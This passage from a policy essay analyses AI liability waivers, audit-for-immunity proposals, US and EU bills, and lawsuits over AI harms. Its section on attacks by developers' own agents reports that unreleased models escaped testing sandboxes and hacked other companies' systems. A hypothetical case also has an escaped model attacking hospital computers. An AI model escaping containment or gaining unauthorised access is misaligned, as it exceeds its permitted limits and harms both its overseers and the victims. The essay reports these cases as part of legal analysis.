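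The rule could also deter the developers that the scheme most needs. In the earlier example with an accurate audit, the marginal developer gains only $1.4 million by upgrading and joining. A 10% chance of losing its waiver because of another client's conduct would cost it slightly more than that, so it would stay out. The careful developer would still join. With the weak audit, the careless developer would also join, because its chance of a waiver would still be worth $18 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of the audit.

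The rule therefore works only if lax IVOs are much more likely than strict ones to lose their licences. The commission might also hesitate to revoke an IVO's licence over one careless company if doing so would expose several careful ones to lawsuits.

### California's SB 813

California legislators put a similar idea into a bill, SB 813. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 text, *SB 813* (2025), the bill would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application if a private body designated by the state's attorney general had certified it. The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection more narrowly, as an affirmative defence against certain civil claims. A valid certificate might make that defence easy to prove.

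Legislators later rewrote the bill. The California Legislature's *SB 813*, an analysis of the early 2026 version, describes a new state commission that would designate IVOs, which could be companies, nonprofits or academic groups. The Assembly approved the final bill 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) reported that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said California had to take the lead in assessing AI's risks because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". The bill became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

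ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the bill as a framework for designating outside organisations that can check whether AI safeguards work as intended. It names the bill's sponsor as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal.

The 2025 text is the relevant one to compare with the other waivers, but its immunity is not a reliable guide to developers' rights in California today. Even without a formal defence, a developer could still show a jury a favourable assessment as evidence of reasonable care, just as a company can point to a recognised cybersecurity framework after a data breach.

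### Protection for publishing documents

Two other bills would protect developers that publish certain documents, without requiring them to pass an audit. The first, U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), known as the RISE Act, covers errors by AI products that professionals use to serve clients in fields such as medicine, law and finance. Before releasing a product, the developer would have to publish:

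- a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, limitations and safeguards
- a model specification, which sets out how the developer intends the model to behave
- guidance for professionals on known failures and suitable uses

The developer could black out parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. If it met these conditions, it would be immune unless it had acted recklessly or wilfully. The bill would override state law on this point, but not for claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

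The Act protects only the developer, so an injured patient could still sue the doctor, which gives doctors good reason to read what developers publish about a product's failures. But the model card has to follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's peers, so if the whole industry discloses little, a developer can qualify by disclosing little.

The developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. It would lose immunity for missing that deadline only if the missing update caused harm afterwards. Suppose the developer learns on 1 March that its model confuses two units of dosage. A patient injured on 20 March could sue it only by proving something worse than carelessness, such as recklessness. If the documents were still unchanged on 10 April, a patient injured that day would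 have to prove that the missing update caused the injury. Because the 30 days start when the developer discovers a failure, the rule gives it some reason not to look for failures.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts how AI will develop, objected that a developer could decline the offer and keep its specifications secret. If immunity is worth $5 million a year to a developer and secrecy is worth $20 million, it will decline, and the public will learn nothing. Those who disclose would therefore mainly be developers with little to hide, although the others would still face ordinary liability.

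Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its intended start date of 1 December 2025 has passed.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), offers protection against much larger claims. A frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms", the gravest outcomes, such as mass casualties, if it published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

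A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. There would be windfall participation if a developer had already done either for other reasons, because it would receive the Illinois waiver without changing anything.

The case for rewarding publication is much weaker here than under the RISE Act. A hospital can read a model card before it buys a product, but the victims of a chemical attack would have had no reason to read a developer's safety protocol and no way to protect themselves if they had. The documents might still help regulators and researchers criticise bad practices. But a developer could publish a weak protocol, and no auditor would have to judge whether it was adequate.

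Illinois's SB 3444 would also waive the claims that Ball's optional threshold would preserve. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $50 billion disaster but could pay no more than $10 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a year, while the developer's expected payment is at most $10 million. Liability already gives the developer too little incentive to prevent the disaster, and SB 3444 would remove that incentive unless the developer had been reckless.

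Supporters could reply that no company can fully insure against such a loss. The SAFETY Act addresses this by capping liability at the amount of insurance the seller must carry, so victims can recover something. SB 3444 would leave them with no claim against a developer that had been merely careless.

OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), but it has stalled. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows. Both chambers passed another bill, SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of the largest frontier developers, Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reported. Illinois legislators were therefore more willing to require audits than to offer developers a liability waiver in exchange for publishing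 documents.

### Compulsory verification under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make audits compulsory nationwide. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that they took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

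The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. One that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion must also hire a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework and its safeguards are adequate. The IVO's assessment matters because a developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

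The IVO would report at least every six months and cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it releases. A developer that refused to hire an IVO could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to stop using it.

The bill gives immunity only to the IVOs, so a good assessment would not protect the developer from lawsuits. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO for death or serious injury but not for property damage, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that had followed the Act and the government's rules would be safe even from that claim.

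A practical reason for this is that few organisations would agree to assess frontier models if one missed danger could bankrupt them. But Edelman concluded from privacy seals that certifiers should be liable for their worst mistakes. The FRONTIER Act relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. That gives IVOs a strong reason to put problems in writing, though it may also encourage them to report trivial ones to protect themselves.

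The Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits or verification, and reporting incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause targets. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect children from harm by AI systems.

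Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so it should remain in force under the exception for general laws. A state waiver might also remain in force, because the Act blocks new obligations on developers and a voluntary waiver imposes none. On that reading, Congress could require audits while a state such as Illinois excused the same developers from liability for some of the harm the audits failed to prevent.

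### Why keep liability alongside audits

Shavell's argument for combining regulation and liability applies closely to the FRONTIER Act. The IVO would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a model can pass that test even if its developer has not made a cheap safety improvement. The model in the earlier example, with $1 billion in benefits and $500 million in expected harm, could pass. A $50 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $250 million, but the test would not require it. A developer that expected to pay for a disaster would have a reason to add the safeguard anyway.

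The assessments would also cover only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They would not cover a chatbot contributing to one death, or a fraud that cost victims $5 million. Lawsuits and other laws would remain the main check on most of the harm that a model might do.

Audits and liability can also reinforce each other. The largest developers would have to publish redacted versions of their IVO reports. If a developer ignored a weakness identified in its report, a later victim could use the report as evidence of carelessness. The reports would also reduce the uncertainty that worries Ball, since courts would have an expert's assessment to work from. Judges and juries would still sometimes make mistakes, and developers would have to pay for both the audits and the lawsuits.

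The Trump administration has preferred lawsuits to new AI rules, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks both wanted to hold developers financially responsible and argued that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. That position is hard to reconcile with a broad federal waiver, which would remove the lawsuits the administration was relying on.

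But existing law may be a weak foundation for this approach. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether developers have a duty to keep their models from contributing to harm, or whether users share the blame for what they ask a model to do. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make such lawsuits easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Until courts or Congress settle these questions, developers cannot know how much a waiver would be worth.

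### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who is covered | What the developer must do | Claims waived | What ends protection | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Frontier developers that opt in | Pass a private body's yearly audit | Tort claims over misuse by others | Non-compliance, gross negligence or worse, or the certifier losing its licence | Ordinary liability |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | Developers that seek certification | Have a model or application certified | Certain civil claims | Loss of certification | Ordinary liability |
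| RISE Act | Developers of AI products for professionals | Publish documents and keep them current | Claims over errors in professional services | Recklessness or worse, or harm from a late update | Ordinary liability |
| SB 3444 | Developers of frontier models | Publish documents, or accept EU or federal terms | Claims over critical harms | Recklessness or intent | Ordinary liability |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest frontier developers, by law | Hire a licensed IVO | None for developers | No protection to lose | Fines of up to $1 million a day |

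Under the four waivers, a developer that stays out faces no penalty and keeps the liability it already has. If that liability is small or uncertain, the developer has little reason to accept an audit. The RISE Act and SB 3444 require developers to publish documents, which is less burdensome than an audit, so these bills could attract developers even if the threat of lawsuits were weak. But careless developers can also qualify more easily.

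### Three harms under each proposal

Three hypothetical cases show how much a waiver's scope matters. In the first, a user steals $5 million from pensioners by having a model write thousands of convincing messages. In the second, a user makes a biological weapon with a model's help, and it kills 300 people. In the third, an unreleased model escapes from a developer's internal test and attacks hospital computers, causing deaths and $2 billion in damage. In each case, the developer was careless, but not grossly negligent or reckless, and had met the conditions for any protection on offer. The table shows whether victims could still bring a negligence claim against the developer.

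| Proposal | Fraud by a user | Attack with a biological weapon | Escape of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, full waiver | No | No | Yes |
| Ball, with a damage threshold | No | Yes, perhaps against a presumption of care | Yes |
| SB 813 (2025 text) | Probably not, if the model was certified | Probably not, if the model was certified | Yes, unless the model was already certified |
| RISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
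| SB 3444 | Yes | No | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under Ball's plan, the pensioners might be able to sue only the thief. Thieves are hard to find and may have spent the money.

After the biological attack, Ball's full waiver and Illinois's SB 3444 would both leave victims without a negligence claim against the developer. To qualify for Ball's waiver, the developer would have had to pass an audit within the past year, and the auditor might have found that the model gave dangerous help. Under SB 3444, the developer could have qualified by publishing a protocol that nobody had checked.

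The developer is hardest to excuse when the unreleased model escapes, because no customer shares the blame. Ball deliberately keeps the developer liable in this case. The summary of SB 3444 refers to critical harms "caused by the frontier model" and does not require misuse, so the waiver would probably cover an accident at the developer if the damage was great enough. The FRONTIER Act would leave the developer liable and require it to report the escape within 72 hours of learning of it.

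The RISE Act would not affect any of these cases, because none involves a professional serving a client. It would matter if a doctor relied on a wrong dosage from an AI product.

A waiver's scope therefore helps determine who applies for it. The RISE Act would appeal most to companies that sell medical or legal tools, and Ball's plan to those whose models are easiest to misuse. SB 3444 would be worth most to developers that think their models could contribute to a catastrophe. This form of adverse selection can arise even among equally careful developers, because some products are more dangerous than others. It need not be a failure if the scheme makes those products safer, but only Ball's plan and the 2025 version of SB 813 would have an outsider check whether it does.

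### What regulators could still do

A tort waiver would not stop a government agency from enforcing consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

Ball's certificate would not protect a developer from such a case, because he limits the waiver to tort claims. SB 3444 refers to liability in general, so it might block some claims by Illinois. But a state law cannot stop a federal agency from enforcing federal law.

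This makes a tort waiver less dangerous, since a careless developer could still face claims from regulators. It also makes the waiver less attractive to developers. If regulators' claims made up 40% of a developer's expected liability, even a complete tort waiver would remove only 60% of it. In the earlier example with an accurate audit, a waiver of that size would attract the careful developer but not the marginal one.

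Consumer protection law could also give the documents that developers publish some legal force. A developer that promised safeguards to gain a waiver and then did not provide them might have deceived its customers. The Federal Trade Commission could act even if victims had lost the right to sue. But the commission would first have to discover that the promise was false, and neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 requires an auditor who might report this.

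## Lawsuits and the problem of tracing harm to a model

The value of a liability waiver depends on how much liability it removes, and nobody yet knows how much frontier developers face. American courts have made few rulings on harm from AI models, and most of those decide whether a case may continue, not who must pay. But the early cases indicate which victims can trace an injury to a particular developer, and therefore which claims a developer would most want to avoid.

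### A software failure that was easy to trace

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate. In a product liability case, the claimant has to prove a defect instead of a breach. After the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, customers could trace the harm unusually easily. Machines that received the faulty update crashed almost at once, CrowdStrike itself explained the mismatch in the code, and Delta could count its cancelled flights.

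Delta's main obstacle was its contract with CrowdStrike. In August 2024 CrowdStrike's lawyer told the airline that the contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of the $500 million Delta estimated it had lost. Biczók and colleagues cite a consensus among legal experts that CrowdStrike's terms probably protect it from repaying customers more than they paid for the product. Software vendors typically buy insurance that covers only this amount.

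Delta tried to avoid the cap by alleging gross negligence, because Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed this claim and one for computer trespass to go ahead, but did not decide whether CrowdStrike owed Delta anything. Other customers may have recovered money elsewhere. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer has refused to cover its losses, arguing that third parties had already compensated the airline in full.

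A waiver would be worth little to a vendor with a contract like this. Suppose its contracts cap total claims at $5 million, and it has a 2% chance each year of an outage that reaches the cap. Waiving all those claims would save it $100,000 a year on average, which would not pay for much of an audit. A claim of gross negligence could exceed the cap, but a waiver like Ball's would not cover it.

A frontier developer can use its terms of service to limit claims by customers, but not claims by people who never agreed to those terms, such as a pensioner whom a customer defrauds using a chatbot. A statutory waiver would therefore be most valuable against claims by these third parties. Such claims are also generally the hardest to prove, so developers may have little to fear from them and less reason to accept audits in exchange for a waiver.

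Developers can also pass some of the cost to others. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complains that frontier developers use contracts with business customers to push liability onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the model. If a customer must reimburse the developer for a third party's claim, and can afford to, the developer has less reason to seek protection from that claim.

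### What AI makes harder to prove

A company's legal duty is uncertain when someone else commits the harmful act. Companies usually have no general duty to stop a stranger's crime, but courts make exceptions. Since a 1976 ruling, for example, California therapists have had to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Courts have not settled whether chatbot companies have a similar duty. An AI agent that acts without instructions raises a further problem, because the main US hacking law requires proof of intent. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anyone being legally responsible.

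To prove a breach, a claimant has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. The developer usually holds the records of the relevant training choices and test results. The Future of Life Institute calls this burden impossible, which seems too strong, since courts can order a company to hand over evidence. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using negligence law to govern foundation models, the versatile models on which most AI products run. He values its flexibility, which lets courts apply it to a new technology without waiting for a statute. But this flexibility also makes it hard for developers to predict what a court would call reasonable.

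To prove causation, the claimant must show which developer's model was involved, that the harm would not have happened without the model's contribution, and that the missing precaution would have prevented it. If a criminal could have got the same help from other models or a library book, the claimant may be unable to show that the model's contribution was necessary. If a better filter would have stopped only some requests of that kind, the claimant may be unable to show that it would have prevented the harm. Courts also ask whether the harm was foreseeable. Douglas argues in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that AI strains foreseeability and causation more than other parts of tort law, because models can fail in unpredictable ways.

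Damage is normally easier to show, at least for a death or a physical injury. But a legal doctrine blocks many claims for purely financial loss.

Humanoid Liability's *AI Legislation* explains that California's AB 316 stops a developer from arguing that it is not responsible because its AI acted autonomously. The developer can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that it took ordinary care, so the law does not make causation easier to prove.

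### Injuries to users

A user's own injury is often the easiest to connect to a model, because there is a record of the conversation. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, the Florida case over a 14-year-old's death by suicide, the family could point to a single chatbot and a long record of messages. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the ruling allowed a product liability claim to proceed, despite the usual American view of software as a service. It adds that many companies may contribute to one AI product, which makes blame hard to divide.

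Character.AI, the company behind the chatbot, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. The settlements suggest the companies took the claims seriously, but they set no precedent, and other developers still have no public figure for what such a death might cost them.

The parties can still dispute causation even with a complete record. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death, though with exceptions. In another case, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine in California, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm. It cited its terms of use and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents maintain that the chatbot encouraged him.

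Legislators could lower this barrier. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft bill, whose long title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine Intelligence*, would require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The chatbot's design or operation would only have to be one of the "contributing factors". Proving this is easier than proving that the user would otherwise have lived. But the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce this duty, so a waiver of private tort claims would not remove it.

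Injuries to users are the strongest evidence that developers already face liability they would want to escape. But this liability may not make the audits proposed for frontier models attractive, because a waiver limited to catastrophes or misuse by others might not cover a vulnerable teenager's claim.

### Injuries by users to other people

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including six children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not alerted the police, and she opened another account. Survivors, witnesses, victims' families and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge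 shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

The victims know which company's model the attacker used, and OpenAI's ban is evidence that it had noticed a danger. But for a claim based on the failure to call the police, the claimants would have to show that the police would probably have acted on a report made eight months before the attack, and that this would have prevented it. A claim based on ChatGPT's later answers avoids that problem, but raises the question of whether the attacker would have carried out the shooting without them. Mother Jones reported that the chatbot gave her advice on an ammunition device and on getting around its own safeguards.

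OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss the California lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company argues that the shooting involves the province's policing, mental-health care, schools and gun laws, and that most witnesses and records are there. The location could greatly affect the cost to OpenAI, because Canada's Supreme Court has limited awards for pain and suffering since 1978, while California juries can award much more.

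On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's conversations secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives and some narrow redactions. OpenAI had cited privacy law and the police investigation, but CP24 reports that the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

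This kind of disclosure harms a developer that is sued, even if it eventually wins. A waiver that ended the case at the start could prevent the disclosure, but an affirmative defence might not. Counting only the damages a court might award therefore understates the value of strong immunity more than the value of a weak defence.

### Attacks by a developer's own agents

Several incidents in 2026 involved no outside user. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes unreleased models that broke out of sandboxes, the sealed environments where developers test them. In one incident, 700 OpenAI agents hacked into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies.

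Harm is comparatively easy to trace when it comes from a developer's own test, because the developer holds the logs and has no customer to blame. The victims are often companies that can afford lawyers, but they may still struggle to recover purely financial losses or to prove that a particular safeguard would have stopped the attack.

Ball's waiver deliberately excludes such escapes, so it would offer nothing to a developer worried mainly about them. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to increase this liability. Their bill would hold developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc describes the test for developers as whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI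 agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, so the bill's prospects are doubtful.

### Harm spread over many victims

Fraud is much harder to trace. Victims may never learn that the thief used AI, much less which model. If 100,000 people each lose $300, the total is $30 million, but no individual would spend thousands of dollars on a lawsuit to recover $300. They would have to sue as a group, and first show that the same model had harmed them all.

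The standard of proof can also make a developer pay for less or more harm than its model caused. Suppose that 2% of people who receive a certain fraudulent message lose money, and that a model's better writing raises this to 3%. The model causes a third of the losses, but each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that it caused theirs. Civil courts generally require a chance above 50%, so on this evidence every claim fails and the developer pays nothing. If the model had raised the rate from 1% to 3%, the chance would be two in three, and the developer could have to pay every victim, including those who would have lost money anyway.

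American courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to trace harm to a particular company. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, sue several manufacturers without knowing which one had made the pills. Each manufacturer's payment could depend on its share of the market. This approach suits AI poorly, because the pills were chemically the same, while models differ in how easily fraudsters can use them. Dividing damages by market share would make a careful developer pay as much as a careless one with the same share.

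Developers expect to pay almost nothing for diffuse harm that is hard to trace to a particular model, so a liability waiver would save them little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability (the stick), immunity for developers that accept audits (the carrot) and no-fault compensation (the net). A compensation fund would suit diffuse harm better than the other two, because victims could receive money without proving which model caused the harm. Someone would still have to verify the losses and decide how much each developer should contribute.

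### A lawsuit to stop development

One group of claimants has tried to avoid having to trace a past injury. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

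A court can order developers to stop without calculating anyone's damages, but the nonprofits face other obstacles. Private parties who sue under California's main unfair-competition statute generally have to show that the practice cost them money or property, and a judge may hesitate to halt an industry over harm that has not yet happened. A successful suit would cost the developers far more than most injury claims, and Ball's waiver would not protect them because it covers only tort claims.

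### Harm too large to pay for

Proving that a model caused the harm matters less when the developer could not pay for the damage. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so it expects to pay at most $2 million a year. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year but save the developer at most $1 million.

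The same limit makes a waiver less attractive. The developer would not spend $10 million on an audit to avoid an expected payment of $2 million. A developer worth $1 trillion with an identical model would expect to pay the full $100 million, so it would want the waiver. Whether a developer volunteers can therefore depend on its wealth, even among developers whose models are equally dangerous. A start-up with a dangerous model and few assets would have the least reason to be careful or to join.

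This calculation treats bankruptcy as no worse for the developer than losing its assets. Managers may fear it more because they would lose their jobs and reputations, and investors might insist on precautions. Liability and the waiver would then both be stronger incentives than calculated here, though probably not by enough to make up the difference between $2 million and $100 million.

Insurance could narrow the gap if developers had to buy it, since insurers would charge them for some of the risk in advance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some of the harms AI causes. It describes some catastrophic risks as uninsurable and recommends wider use of punitive damages for those.

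### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, argues that current law does too little to deter AI risk because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. He would apply strict liability and make punitive damages easier to award. After an accident small enough for the developer to pay for, courts could then also charge it for having risked a disaster too large to pay for. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, calls these smaller accidents "nearly catastrophic".

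In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the chance of the catastrophe by the harm the developer could not pay for, then divides by the chance of the smaller accident. Suppose releasing a model brings a 1 in 1 million chance of $10 trillion in harm beyond what its developer could pay, which is an expected harm of $10 million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit, the punitive award should be $10 billion. Before the release, the developer's expected payment for the catastrophic risk would then be $10 million, the same as if it could pay for the catastrophe itself.

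AXRP raises the possibility that smaller accidents are too rare for the proposal to work. If the chance of one were 1 in 100,000, the award in this example would have to be $1 trillion, which few developers could pay. If a catastrophe came without warning, no court could have imposed the award beforehand. The proposal is most useful for risks that first appear in milder forms, such as models that break out of tests and attack other companies.

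Another objection in the interview is that a developer that considers a catastrophe almost impossible may also expect few near misses, and so may ignore the threat of punitive damages. Compulsory insurance would help because the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the danger rather than the developer's. Courts would also struggle to estimate the risk, and a jury that put the chance of an unprecedented disaster at ten times its true level would make the award ten times too large.

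Changing the law would also be difficult. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $20 million of harm, the award in the example would be 500 times the compensation. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil agrees with critics that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, but maintains that courts and legislators could adapt it.

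Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, considers it premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming, and he supports a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that a moratorium could replace emerging accountability with a regulatory vacuum. Frazier's concern about unclear standards is reasonable, but it applies more to negligence than to strict liability, under which a court need not decide how careful the developer should have been.

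Weil's proposal depends on lawsuits over moderately serious accidents, so it conflicts with some versions of the audit bargain. One option Ball suggests, a waiver of all claims below $500 million, would prevent many of these lawsuits. The developer would then be liable only for disasters it might be unable to pay for.

### Laws that would raise liability

The European Union has gone furthest in helping claimants get evidence from developers. Its member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. A claimant must still show damage, a defect and a causal link. But once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant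 evidence, with protection for trade secrets.

A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes causation. In technically complex cases, if the claimant faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or causation, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

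The directive also prevents a developer from reducing its liability because a third party, such as a malicious user, contributed to the damage. This helps people injured by a user, although the model must still have been defective. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some losses of property or data. The directive might help the family of a harmed teenager a good deal, but it would not help most fraud victims because it excludes purely financial loss.

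The directive's most important provision for the audit bargain is that neither national law nor a contract can limit this liability to injured people. A European country therefore could not waive these claims for a developer that passes an audit. An American waiver would not remove them either, so a developer that sells in both markets would still be exposed to European claims.

American proposals are less advanced. On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. A developer's contracts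 do not bind third parties, so the draft would increase the liability that a statutory waiver is best suited to remove.

An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). It would apply to any lawsuit begun after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section*). A developer could therefore become liable for models it had already released, and a certificate that protected only future releases would not cover them.

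The model bill from Future of Life Institute covers only catastrophes. It would hold developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations strictly liable if a model caused:

- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 serious injuries
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Under the bill, victims would not have to prove a defect. If several developers were responsible for the harm, they would be jointly liable, so victims could collect the full amount from whichever could pay. The bill would treat frontier development like blasting or storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when people are careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* makes the same comparison.

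The bill would also void contracts that force other companies to reimburse the developer, and it would hold a developer that publishes its model's weights liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophes. It would solve the problem of proving carelessness, but victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm. It also would not ensure that developers could pay damages, and the institute's summary mentions no insurance requirement.

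| Law or proposal | Status | What the claimant need not prove | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Carelessness, and sometimes a defect or causation | Damage and a plausible case |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Carelessness | Harm by the developer's agent |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Model text, not yet law | Carelessness or a defect | Catastrophic harm caused by the model |

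### Whether liability has to come first

Biczók and colleagues put stronger liability at the centre of their design because software vendors currently have little to gain from a waiver. The joining condition supports them, because a waiver of claims that nobody can enforce is worth nothing, however little the audit costs. Their argument seems clearly right for fraud and many other diffuse harms.

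A liability waiver could still attract developers before any court had ordered a large payment, if it spared them the legal fees, settlements and risk of embarrassing disclosures they already face. Companies sought SAFETY Act approval for years although no court had tested its protection, partly because customers valued the approval. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill on critical harms while the law on such harms was unsettled, which is evidence that a developer can want protection from an uncertain threat. But the bill asked only for published documents, so OpenAI's support does not show that it would have accepted a demanding audit in return.

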